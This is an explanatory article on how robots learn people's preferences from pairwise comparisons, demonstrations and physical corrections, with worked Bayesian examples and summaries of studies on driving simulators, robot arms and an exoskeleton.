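# How robots learn people's preferences by asking questions and through physical interaction

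## How a robot learns a goal from a person's comparisons

In preference-based reward learning, a robot learns how a person wants a task done from that person's judgements of its behaviour. Usually, the person sees two ways of doing the task and picks the better one. A program uses a series of these choices to estimate a score for every way of doing the task, and the robot plans the behaviour with the highest score. Engineers use these methods where a good score is hard to write by hand and where people differ in what they want, such as in driving style or the gait of a powered exoskeleton. In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) combined the comparison methods in one mathematical framework and tested them on simulated cars, household robot arms and an exoskeleton.

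### Trajectories, features and rewards

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The robot has to learn not to tilt the mug so far that the coffee spills, which is plainly a mistake, and also how high above the table this person likes the mug to be carried, which is a matter of taste.

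One attempt at the task is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish: ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T). For the arm, a state holds the positions and velocities of the joints, and an action holds the torques that the motors apply. Nobody has opinions about joint torques, so engineers summarise a trajectory by a few features, which are measurable properties such as how upright the cup stays and how close to the table it travels. Write Φ(ξ) for the list of feature values. The reward function then gives the trajectory a score,

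R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

where the weights w fix how much each feature counts. If the first feature is uprightness and the second is closeness to the table, a person with weights (1, 0) cares only about the coffee staying in the cup, and a person with weights (0, 1) cares only about the cup staying low. The robot knows the features and has to learn the weights.

That is a strong assumption. If the person dislikes the motor noise and no feature measures noise, no choice of weights can represent that preference. Researchers accept the restriction mostly for computational reasons. Bıyık explains that tracking uncertainty over the reward becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows.

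A robot could store the trajectory the person liked instead of learning a reward, but then it couldn't apply what it was taught to new situations. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person teaches a robot arm to move closer to one table, and an arm that has learned a reward will also move closer to a second table.

### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

The older way to find the weights is to watch an expert. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that explains good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The expert can guide the arm by hand or steer it from a distance with a joystick (teleoperation). The program then looks for weights under which those demonstrations score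 well.

Infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a trivial example, a reward function that scores every trajectory the same and so makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's. This ambiguity matters less for pure imitation. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. The ambiguity causes problems when the robot faces situations that weren't in the demonstrations. Suppose the person always carried the cup low because the low route was shortest. A robot that infers that the person prefers low cups will take a detour to keep the cup low in a kitchen where the low route is longer.

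Most methods also allow for imperfect experts, commonly by assuming that the probability of a demonstration rises exponentially with its reward, P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β R(ξ)), where β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the person demonstrates what they want. This accounts for random slips, but not for a person who physically can't produce the motion they have in mind. That is usually the case with robot arms, because the person has to coordinate six or seven joints at once.

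In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a Franka arm three tasks by hand-guiding, joystick and hand gestures, then replayed all 168 demonstrations on the robot. Picking up a peg succeeded in 88% to 99% of replays, depending on the method. Wrapping a cable around a fixture succeeded in 58% of replays after hand-guiding, 53% after joystick control and 49% after gestures. About 4% of the demonstrations were unsafe to repeat. The study was small, with eight people and one test board, and it measured replay without any reward learning. But the failures bear directly on reward learning because participants usually understood the goal but couldn't make the arm achieve it. Typically, the grasp slipped or the alignment was imprecise.

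Hand-guiding is the most intuitive method, but the person must mind the whole arm and not only the gripper, since an elbow in an awkward position can spoil the next part of the motion. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared hand-guiding with teleoperation by virtual-reality controller and by spacemouse (a one-handed device for moving the gripper in all directions) in a study with 12 students. The participants found hand-guiding the least frustrating and the most physically tiring, and most would choose teleoperation for collecting data in bulk. In analysing the quality of the recordings, Li and colleagues discarded the data of the six non-experts, a group that includes household robot owners, because it was too noisy and varied too much from person to person.

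Demonstrations can also mislead a robot when the person giving them is skilled. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Even a flawless recording of their own driving would then teach the car the wrong style.

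### The choice model

Comparing asks less of the person than demonstrating. Someone who could never steer seven joints can still see that one path spills coffee and the other doesn't. But people answer inconsistently, particularly when the options are close, so the robot needs a choice model: an assumed probability of each answer, given the reward function. Nearly all the work in this area uses the softmax model, which for two options goes by the name Bradley–Terry:

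P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp R(A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))), so only the difference between the two rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, the person picks A half the time. The probability of picking A rises to 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, to 0.88 if it is higher by 2, and to 0.98 if it is higher by 4.

The robot combines the choice model with a belief, a probability distribution over possible weights. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after each answer:

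new belief in w ∝ P(answer | query, w) × old belief in w

Here the query is the pair of trajectories the robot shows the person. Suppose the robot considers only three candidates for the weights, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and initially treats them as equally likely. It shows the person two paths. Path A has features (2, 0) and keeps the cup level but high, while path B has features (0, 2) and keeps the cup low but tilts it. The person picks A.

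| Candidate weights | R(A) | R(B) | Probability of picking A | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last column is calculated by multiplying each prior belief by the probability of the answer, which gives 0.294, 0.040 and 0.167, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.5. Belief in (0.5, 0.5) does not change, because a person with those weights would pick A with probability 0.5, which is also the average probability of that answer over the three candidates.

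Real systems let the weights vary continuously, so they represent the belief with samples instead of a table. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), for instance, starts from a uniform belief, applies the same update, and draws samples from the result using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique for distributions that have no simple formula.

The more reliable the engineer assumes the person is, the more one answer changes the robot's belief. The general formula represents this assumption by multiplying every reward by a rationality coefficient β, which is 1 in the table. With β = 5, the same answer nearly eliminates (0, 1), and the belief becomes roughly 0.67, 0.00 and 0.33. With β = 0.1, the answer barely changes the belief, which becomes roughly 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. If the engineer sets β too high, one careless answer can nearly rule out the correct goal.

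Bıyık cites support for the softmax model from psychology and neuroscience, and according to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), it has also recovered reward functions from the answers of vision-language models, which are AI models that process images together with text. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) criticizes the assumption that people respond purely to reward, which ignores what they pay attention to. It gives each feature in each query its own coefficient, which is zero if the person did not attend to that feature. In the coffee example, suppose the person noticed only the cup's tilt, not its height. Choosing A then provides no evidence about height, and the robot's updated beliefs are about 0.42, 0.24 and 0.35. The belief in (0, 1) is three times what the standard model gives. However, the robot has to assume, before it asks, which features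 the person will look at.

### Show, ask, update, replan

The robot learns little from a single comparison. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out in *APReL*, a software library for these methods, that the answer to a question with two options contains at most one bit of information. The answer in the table provided about a third of a bit, reducing uncertainty over the three candidates from 1.58 bits to 1.27. So the robot has to repeat the process. Each time, it shows two trajectories, asks which is better, updates the belief, replans, and picks the next pair.

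Replanning is simple when the reward is a weighted sum, because the trajectory with the highest expected reward is the one that scores highest under the average weights. After the person picks A, the average weights are about (0.75, 0.25). Suppose there is also a path C with features (1.5, 1.5), on which the cup stays fairly level and fairly low. Path A now scores 1.51 and path C scores 1.50, so the robot would follow A.

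Suppose the robot next asks the person to compare A with C, and the person picks C. The belief shifts to 0.45, 0.13 and 0.42, and the average weights to (0.66, 0.34). Path A drops to 1.32 while C stays at 1.50, so the robot changes its plan. It does so even though its uncertainty about the weights has risen from 1.27 bits to 1.43, because this answer partly offset the first. A question can be useful for what it reveals about the weights or for how it affects the robot's final behaviour, and researchers have proposed rules for choosing questions that differ partly in which of these they aim for.

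The calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the earlier ones, given the weights. If a person remembers their last answer and tries to stay consistent with it, that assumption is false, and the robot will be more confident than it should be.

Comparing two trajectories is the simplest case. Bıyık's thesis extends the scheme so that a person can pick the best of several trajectories, rank them, label each as bad, neutral or good, or mark on a slider how much better one is than another. Demonstrations can also inform the starting belief.

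### Watching, touching and wearing the robot

The mathematics is much the same whether the person sits at a screen or stands inside the machine, but what the person can perceive and what can go wrong differ a great deal between the two.

A person who only watches can judge trajectories in a simulator or on video, from a safe distance. The robot can therefore show bad options, such as a car swerving across lanes, if the answer would be informative. This method takes up the person's time, since each answer gives the robot only a little information. The person also misses what a screen can't convey, such as the stiffness of an arm or the jolt of a hard stop.

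Touch lets the person intervene during the task. Under impedance control, the most common scheme for arms that work near people, the arm gives way to a push like a damped spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so someone who wants the coffee lower must keep pushing. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as a correction that gives evidence about the weights, and the arm changes the rest of its motion accordingly. But pushes are imprecise. A person who presses the arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup slightly, and a program that treats every aspect of the push as intended will wrongly infer that the person prefers the cup tilted. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. Touching a moving machine also carries a physical risk.

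People who wear a robot judge it partly by comfort and balance. Bıyık's thesis includes experiments with Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton from the company Wandercraft with six motorised joints on each leg. The program varied step length, step duration and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. The wearer has to walk in a gait to judge it, so asking about an unpleasant gait causes discomfort even when the answer is informative. In the trials that checked the learned preferences of three wearers, the researchers left out gaits that the program had placed in the worst category, to spare the wearers discomfort. The program's predictions about those gaits therefore went unchecked.

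## A simulated car: generating questions that narrow down the reward

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program in a driving simulator invent its own questions, based purely on what it would learn from the answers. Most earlier active methods searched a fixed or sampled set of options. That works poorly for driving, because each query consists of two continuous trajectories and the traffic situation in which both take place. The researchers expected any prepared list to miss the most instructive combinations.

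The simulated road has an orange car, whose driving the person judges, and a white car. Each query fixes the starting positions and the white car's movements, then shows two ways the orange car could drive over the next five time steps. Sadigh (2017) calls the part that both trajectories share the "scenario" in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, the doctoral thesis that describes the method at length. The program designs the scenario as well as the trajectories, so it can create situations that rarely appear in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

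Five features describe a trajectory:

- how close the car comes to the edge of the road
- how far it strays from its lane
- the squared difference between its speed and the speed limit
- its heading relative to the road
- how close it comes to the white car, with a gap ahead or behind counting as closer than the same gap to the side

The program uses the same five weights in every scenario, even though a driver's preferences may vary with the traffic. It starts with a uniform belief over all weight vectors of length 1 or less. This limit does not exclude any ordering of trajectories, because doubling every weight never changes which trajectory scores higher. But under the softmax choice model, longer weight vectors imply more consistent answers, much as a larger β does, so the limit also restricts how reliable the program can assume the person is.

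### Volume removal

Write ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) for the difference between the features of the two trajectories. The softmax probability of picking A is then 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ)). If the program updates the belief by Bayes' rule but skips the final rescaling, the total shrinks, and the amount lost is the volume removed. The program can't know the answer in advance, so it looks for the query with the best worst case:

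maximise over ψ: min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

Here E is the average over the current belief, and ψ must come from two trajectories that the car can physically drive in the same scenario.

Since 1 − P(A | w) equals P(B | w), the two quantities in the formula are the predicted probabilities of the two answers. They add up to 1, so the objective can't exceed 0.5. It reaches 0.5 when the program predicts that the person is equally likely to pick either trajectory. In the coffee example with three candidate weights, the program initially gives path A an even chance against path B, so either answer removes 0.5. It gives A a chance of only 0.39 against path C, and if the person picks C, the answer removes only 0.39. The program would therefore ask about A and B. Two identical trajectories also score 0.5, a flaw that helps explain why later work moved to mutual information.

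### Synthesising the query

The program estimates these averages from M samples of the belief, w₁, …, w_M:

E[1 − P(A | w)] ≈ (1/M) Σ (1 − P(A | wᵢ))

This expression changes smoothly with ψ, and ψ changes smoothly with the starting positions and the cars' controls. The program can therefore calculate how a slightly different turn of the wheel would affect the volume removed. It repeatedly adjusts the whole query to increase that volume, until no small change increases it further. The result may be only a local optimum, meaning that a quite different query could remove more.

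Drawing the samples is feasible because the belief is log-concave, which means its logarithm curves downwards everywhere and the belief can't have several peaks. The uniform starting belief and each softmax factor are log-concave, and multiplying log-concave functions gives another log-concave function, so the belief stays log-concave however many answers come in. The program samples it with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the possible weights that spends more time where the belief is higher.

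Sadigh also replaces the softmax factor with min(1, exp(I w · ψ)), where I is +1 if the person picked A and −1 if they picked B. This function is always at its maximum at w = 0, so the walk can start there without a separate optimisation to find a good starting point. The replacement loses some information. When the person picks A, weights that give A and B equal reward get as much credit as weights that clearly favour A. In the coffee example, after the person picks A over B, the simplified rule gives beliefs of 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, compared with 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33 under softmax.

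### What the bound guarantees

The program plans one question ahead. Planning the best series of questions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems. Looking only one question ahead could waste many questions, but the theorem in Sadigh's thesis limits that waste. The one-step method removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, if the best strategy removes a certain volume with 10 questions, the one-step method removes, on average, at least 63% of that volume with 10 questions and 95% with 30.

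The proof relies on a form of diminishing returns called adaptive submodularity. A question removes at least as much volume when asked early as it would after other questions have narrowed the belief. Mathematicians had already shown that choosing the best next step each time achieves at least a fixed fraction of the optimum for functions with this property.

This guarantee assumes that the person's mistakes follow the softmax model, and it doesn't account for errors from sampling or from getting stuck in a local optimum. It also compares the method only with the best strategy for the same set of feasible queries. If the car's dynamics allow no pair of trajectories that separates two goals, both strategies fail. So the theorem gives no number of questions after which the program has learned the weights, and Sadigh says explicitly that one can't make strict claims about convergence in general.

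### Testing the questions

The researchers chose hidden true weights and simulated an ideal user who answered according to them. They measured success as the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones. This average starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the sampled weights all point in the same direction as the true ones.

They compared the method with two baselines. A non-active version picked the scenario at random, drew two weight vectors from the current belief, and showed the best trajectory for each. This baseline is fairly demanding because both options are sensible ways to drive given what the program has learned so far. A non-synthesis version searched for informative queries only within a sampled set. The full method learned weights closer to the truth than either (paired t-tests, t(1999) = 122.4 against the non-active version and 35.4 against the non-synthesis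 version, both p < .0001). With 2,000 pairs of measurements, even a small advantage would be statistically significant. Dividing each t-value by the square root of 2,000 gives the size of the advantage, which is about 2.7 standard deviations of the paired differences over the non-active version and about 0.8 over the non-synthesis version. Choosing informative questions therefore mattered a good deal more than generating them from scratch.

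A further simulation helps to explain why. The researchers let the methods choose the feature difference ψ directly, without having to find trajectories that produce it. Active choice still helped, but synthesis no longer outperformed choosing from a sampled set. With only five features, a sampled set covers the possible differences well, and searching a list can't get stuck in a local optimum. Synthesis was useful only when the program had to find real trajectories in a much larger space.

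In the study with people, each participant answered 10 questions, and the program started from a reference belief instead of a uniform one. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so participants rated driving based on the learned weights on a 7-point scale. They also rated driving from slightly altered weights, to test whether the learned ones were at least a local best, and from heavily altered weights as a basic check. They preferred the driving that came from the learned weights. However, most participants ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh attributes to the limited features and simulator. The study therefore shows that ten answers can produce driving that people like, but it doesn't show that the program adapted to individual taste, since everyone shared a starting belief and much the same driving might have pleased them all from the start.

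### The wait between questions

Each new question requires a new set of samples and a new optimisation, and the person has to wait for both. According to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, synthesising queries from continuous states and actions made these methods extremely slow, and participants in a study by Palan and colleagues raised concerns about the speed.

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) proposed that the program prepare several questions at once. Their experiments used batches of 10, so the program had to resample the belief only once for every 10 answers. They also replaced synthesis with selection from a fixed pool. The program samples 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance, computes their feature differences once, and picks every later question from these pairs. They did this partly because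 continuous optimisation tends to repeat the same question, or nearly the same one, within a batch.

The drawback is that the program must choose all ten questions before it receives any answers. Ideally, it would choose the batch whose answers, taken together, are the most uncertain under the current belief. But ten answers have 1,024 possible combinations, and a pool of 500,000 pairs contains roughly 10⁵⁰ batches of ten. Finding the best batch would require an exhaustive search, which is infeasible.

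The obvious approximation is to score every query separately and take the ten best. This greedy selection treats the ten answers as independent, and they aren't. If the most informative query asks whether the person would leave the lane to keep up speed, the next nine may ask almost exactly the same thing. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore keep the 200 best queries and thin them out by one of three rules:

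- **Medoid selection** groups the 200 feature differences into ten clusters and takes the most central member of each.
- **Boundary medoid selection** first discards everything except the outermost points (those on the convex hull), then clusters what is left, which spreads the batch more widely.
- **Successive elimination** repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and drops the less informative of the two, until ten remain.

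Successive elimination uses the information score throughout, while the clustering rules use it only to choose the initial 200 queries. It also always keeps the most informative query, because it removes a query only in favor of a more informative one. Greedy selection always keeps that query too. For these two rules, Bıyık and Sadigh could extend the 2017 guarantee, with an extra factor of the batch size b: the program removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best strategy after asking b ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For ε = 0.05 and batches of ten, that is about 30 times as many questions as the best strategy, rather than three times as many. The proof makes the pessimistic assumption that the program learns nothing from the other nine questions in each batch, so the number of extra questions should be much smaller when the batch is varied.

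The extended 2024 version scores queries by mutual information instead of volume removal and adds a selection method based on determinantal point processes, probability distributions over sets that favour diverse ones. In the standard construction each item has a quality q, each pair of items has a similarity s, and the probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of a matrix made from these numbers. For two queries the determinant is

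q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

Two queries of quality 1 that are nearly the same, with s = 0.9, have a determinant of 0.19. Two weaker queries of quality 0.8 that have little in common, with s = 0.1, have a determinant of 0.41, so the process is about twice as likely to choose them. The determinant thus weighs information against variety. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* ranks this method above the simpler rules in performance, though unlike them, it has settings that an engineer must tune.

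Batches also let several people answer at the same time, since no question in a batch depends on the answer to another. This speeds up data collection only if those people want roughly the same thing. For a car learning one passenger's preferences, the only benefit is the shorter wait.

### Changing the environment as well

A pool of trajectories recorded in one environment can only reveal preferences about features that vary in that environment. If every route to a customer's door runs over asphalt, no comparison of routes will show whether the customer minds the delivery robot crossing grass. The 2017 program could already vary the starting positions and the other car's movements. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also varies the surroundings, such as the surface of a street or the position of objects on a table. It makes these changes in simulation, and the robot then applies the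 learned weights in the real environment.

CRED runs one search inside another. The inner search looks for the most informative pair of trajectories in a given environment. It draws many weight vectors from the belief, keeps a few that point in very different directions, and plans the trajectory that would be best if each were the person's true weights. It then calculates the mutual information for every pair of these trajectories and returns the pair with the highest value. The non-active baseline of 2017 also showed trajectories that were optimal for sampled weights, but it chose the two samples at random.

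The outer search looks for the environment in which that best pair is most informative. Trying an environment takes a lot of computation, so CRED uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which ones to try. It fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, to the results from the environments already tried. For each untried environment, the Gaussian process gives a predicted information gain μ and an uncertainty σ. CRED next tries the environment with the highest μ + κσ, where the constant κ sets how much weight the uncertainty gets.

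Tung and colleagues tested the method in three simulated domains, each with 10 simulated users who had different true weights. In Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a craft has to land on a pad, CRED could change the wind. In a tabletop task, where a robot arm carries coffee across a cluttered table, it could move the objects. In a delivery task on a street network from real maps, it could change the street surfaces. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and learned reward over a grid of feature values. CRED reached 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 on the tabletop and 0.906 in the delivery task. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions in Lunar Lander and 10 on the tabletop, while the delivery task took around 16 questions to converge. A baseline that mostly followed the best policy for the average weights, with some random exploration, levelled off at around 0.6 after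 about eight questions.

Removing either search lowered the final accuracy or slowed the learning. Choosing environments at random generally did worse than searching for them, except in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive with CRED. Those trajectories didn't have to reach the destination, so they covered a wider range of features. In a study where 25 participants each answered six questions per task under each method, people found such wandering routes harder to judge.

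| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories, random environments | Policy for the average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The differences between CRED and each alternative were statistically significant, except for the difference in tabletop accuracy between CRED and random trajectories. Both methods had a few outliers there, and Tung and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't follow the instructions.

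Those instructions limit what the study can show about personal taste. The researchers needed known preferences to compare with CRED's estimates, so they told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. The study therefore measures how well CRED recovers an assigned preference. The researchers also chose how much each feature should count. On the tabletop, they gave electronics a weight of −2.0 and path length a weight of −1.0, but a participant who merely avoided the laptop had no reason to make exactly that trade-off.

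CRED also requires a lot of computation to generate questions, which is the problem that batches were meant to solve. For every environment it tries, it has to plan a trajectory for each sampled weight vector, and in Lunar Lander that involves training a policy by reinforcement learning. Tung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest evaluating several environments in parallel.

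## A household robot arm: choosing questions a person can answer

Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast to move when it clears plates from a kitchen table. It starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. If it then chooses a question to try to halve the possibilities, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a difference nobody can see. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) used this example in *Asking Easy Questions* to argue against volume removal, the rule that chose the questions in the driving simulator. They tested a replacement in simulation and on a Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-joint arm.

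### Why a useless question scores well

Volume removal gives its top score to any question whose answers look equally likely to the robot. That happens when the robot can't tell which of two goals the person has and each goal clearly favours a different path. It also happens when both paths are equally good whatever the person wants, so the person has no reason to choose one over the other.

A question whose options are all the same trajectory is the extreme case. With K identical options, each answer has probability 1/K for every possible set of weights, and the expected volume removed is 1 − 1/K. Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question can score higher, although the robot learns nothing from the answer. They add that volume removal works in practice because its search tends to stop at a local optimum, which may be more informative than the global one.

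### Mutual information

Their replacement is the mutual information between the answer and the weights:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. H(answer) measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. H(answer | w) measures how unsure a person with weights w would be about their answer, and E averages this over the robot's belief about w. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person would give it confidently.

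The formula measures the expected drop in the robot's uncertainty about the weights, H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]. It has no separate bonus for easy questions, but a question scores lower when the person is unsure how to answer it, because a near-random answer carries little information.

In the coffee example, path A keeps the cup level but high, path B keeps it low but tilted, and path C is a compromise. With the three candidate weights equally likely, the possible questions score as follows.

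| Question | Volume removed, worst case | Robot's uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Person's own expected uncertainty (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| A or an identical A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

Volume removal can't distinguish the identical pair from the pair A and B. It also ranks the identical pair above the pair A and C, even though asking about A and C would teach the robot something.

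Mutual information takes about as much computation as volume removal. The program draws M samples of the weights and calculates

I ≈ (1/M) Σ Σ P(answer | w) log₂ [ M · P(answer | w) / Σ P(answer | w′) ]

where the outer sums run over the answers and the sampled weights, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the samples again.

The new rule loses a theoretical guarantee. The 2019 paper claimed that choosing each question by mutual information produces a series close to the best possible, as choosing by volume removal does. The later journal article says that no such guarantee holds, because mutual information lacks the adaptive form of diminishing returns that the proof needs. In the coffee example, after the person has picked A over B, asking the same question again would yield about 0.20 bits, but if the person then picks C over A, the value of repeating the first question rises to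 0.23 bits. Bıyık and colleagues also play down the guarantee for volume removal in the journal article, since volume in an unrescaled belief is a poor indicator of how well the robot learns.

### Did people find the questions easier?

With simulated users, choosing questions by mutual information led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four test tasks: an abstract linear system, the driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch arm that reaches past an obstacle. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to the questions chosen by mutual information, particularly the early ones.

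Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulators and 12 for the physical Fetch robot. Each participant first ranked the features, described in plain language, and then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each rule. After every question, participants rated on a 7-point scale how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the options apart.

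Participants rated the mutual-information questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced more pairs that people couldn't tell apart, significantly so for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end of the two simulator tasks, participants compared the best trajectory under each learned reward and preferred the one from mutual information (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this comparison on the Fetch because planning optimal arm motions took too much computation. The results from the physical robot are therefore evidence that the questions were easier, but they don't show whether the robot learned better behaviour. Participants had ranked the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so they were probably more consistent than ordinary users would be.

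Bıyık and colleagues cite work by Habibian and colleagues suggesting that questions chosen to be easy can mislead people into thinking the robot does not understand what it has already learned.

### Allowing "about equal"

A person who sees no difference between two options can only guess if the program insists on a choice. Bıyık and colleagues therefore added a third answer, "about equal", with a parameter δ for the smallest difference in reward that the person notices:

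P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

With δ = 0, this reduces to the softmax model. With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a person who values two paths equally says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each path 27% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 2, the person picks A 73% of the time, says "about equal" 22% of the time, and picks B 5% of the time.

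The third answer also helps the robot learn: if someone says "about equal" to A and B, the robot's belief in the balanced weights (0.5, 0.5) rises from 0.33 to 0.51. Offering this answer also partly fixes volume removal, which scores a question highest when all the answers are equally likely. An identical pair no longer gets the top score, because "about equal" is now the most likely answer to it. In simulation, the extra option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning under both rules, though mutual information still did better. The option helped even when the program had to estimate δ, which varied between 0 and 2 across the simulated users. The study with people didn't test the option, because participants had to choose one of the two trajectories.

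### When to stop

Each question takes up someone's time. Bıyık and colleagues give every question a penalty c, choose the question with the highest I − c, and stop when that highest value is negative. In the coffee example with a penalty of 0.25 bits per question, the robot would ask about A and B, since 0.32 exceeds 0.25. After the person picks A, it would stop, because no question about these three paths would then be worth more than 0.20 bits.

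The proof that this is the right moment to stop relies on the fact that a series of questions fixed in advance never yields more information than the sum of what each question would yield if the robot asked it now. So if no single question is worth asking, no fixed series is either. But the robot picks each question after receiving the previous answer, and an answer can make another question more valuable, as in the coffee example. The rule can therefore make the robot stop too early.

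A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to express the demand on a person's time and patience as a penalty, in bits, for each question. The researchers tuned the penalty on 100 simulated users so that questioning ended roughly when the learned weights stopped getting closer to the true ones. On 100 other simulated users, the robot stopped close to the best moment. An engineer can't tune the penalty that way for a real person, because nobody knows the true weights. The penalty can also vary with the question. One version favoured pairs that differ mainly in a single feature, on the assumption that people find them easier to interpret.

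### Starting from a demonstration

Even well-chosen comparisons begin slowly when the robot knows nothing. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, proposed a method called DemPref that starts with a demonstration. The demonstration shapes the starting belief,

b₀(w) ∝ exp(β w · Φ(ξ)) × uniform belief

and the robot then refines the belief by asking questions. In the journal article, β is usually 0.02 for demonstrations, against an implicit 1 for answers, so the robot trusts what people choose far more than what they manage to do with a controller.

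In simulation, a program given one demonstration needed 10 questions to reach an accuracy that otherwise took 30 in the driving simulator, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 on the simulated Fetch. Three demonstrations didn't always work better than one. On the Fetch, the program learned more slowly with three. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations' lower quality, since several poor demonstrations concentrate the program's belief on the wrong preferences, which the answers then have to correct.

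They also tried keeping the demonstration on screen as a third option beside two new trajectories. The person ranks all three, and the favourite replaces the demonstration in the next round. This helped most when the demonstration was bad. In Lunar Lander, the program learned as much from 10 of these questions as from about 20 ordinary ones.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that the robot should collect passive data, such as demonstrations, before it asks questions. A demonstration carries the same information about the weights whenever it arrives, because the person gives it without regard to the robot's questions. But the robot chooses its questions based on what it already knows, and questions that take the demonstration into account are at least as informative as questions chosen without it.

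This argument holds exactly for a single question. For a series, it also assumes that picking the best next question each time leads to the best series, which the one-step method doesn't guarantee. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better in all four tasks. Leaving the demonstration out did much more harm, at least in the early questions. The simulated demonstration was the best trajectory in a pool of 500,000 pairs, so these runs don't show what happens when a person's clumsy attempt comes first.

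Palan and colleagues compared DemPref with learning from demonstrations alone in a study of 15 people, six of them with some experience in robotics. Participants used a keyboard to steer a physical Fetch arm towards a goal while avoiding a block and keeping the gripper low. They gave five demonstrations for the demonstration-only method, inverse reinforcement learning, and one demonstration plus answers to 15 questions for DemPref. The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward and ran it on the robot with the objects in new positions.

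Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and they would rather use it again (p = 0.02 for both). The robot that learned only from demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal. Its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one test layout the block stood closer to the arm, so moving forward lowered the reward more than reaching the goal raised it.

However, people didn't find DemPref easier to use (p = 0.297). The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, which adds up to over 11 minutes of waiting. It still chose questions by volume removal, and one participant found it "tricky to understand" what the questions were about. The study also didn't test questions alone, so we can't tell from it how much the demonstration contributed for real users.

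### Judging a question by its effect on behaviour

A robot that chooses questions by mutual information tries to learn about the weights, including differences between weights that never affect what it does. Wilde, Kulić and Smith object to this in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020). They sampled 3,000 random weight vectors in the driving simulator and compared each with one user's true weights. The distances from the true weights varied smoothly, but the quality of the driving took only a few distinct values, because many different weights led to much the same path.

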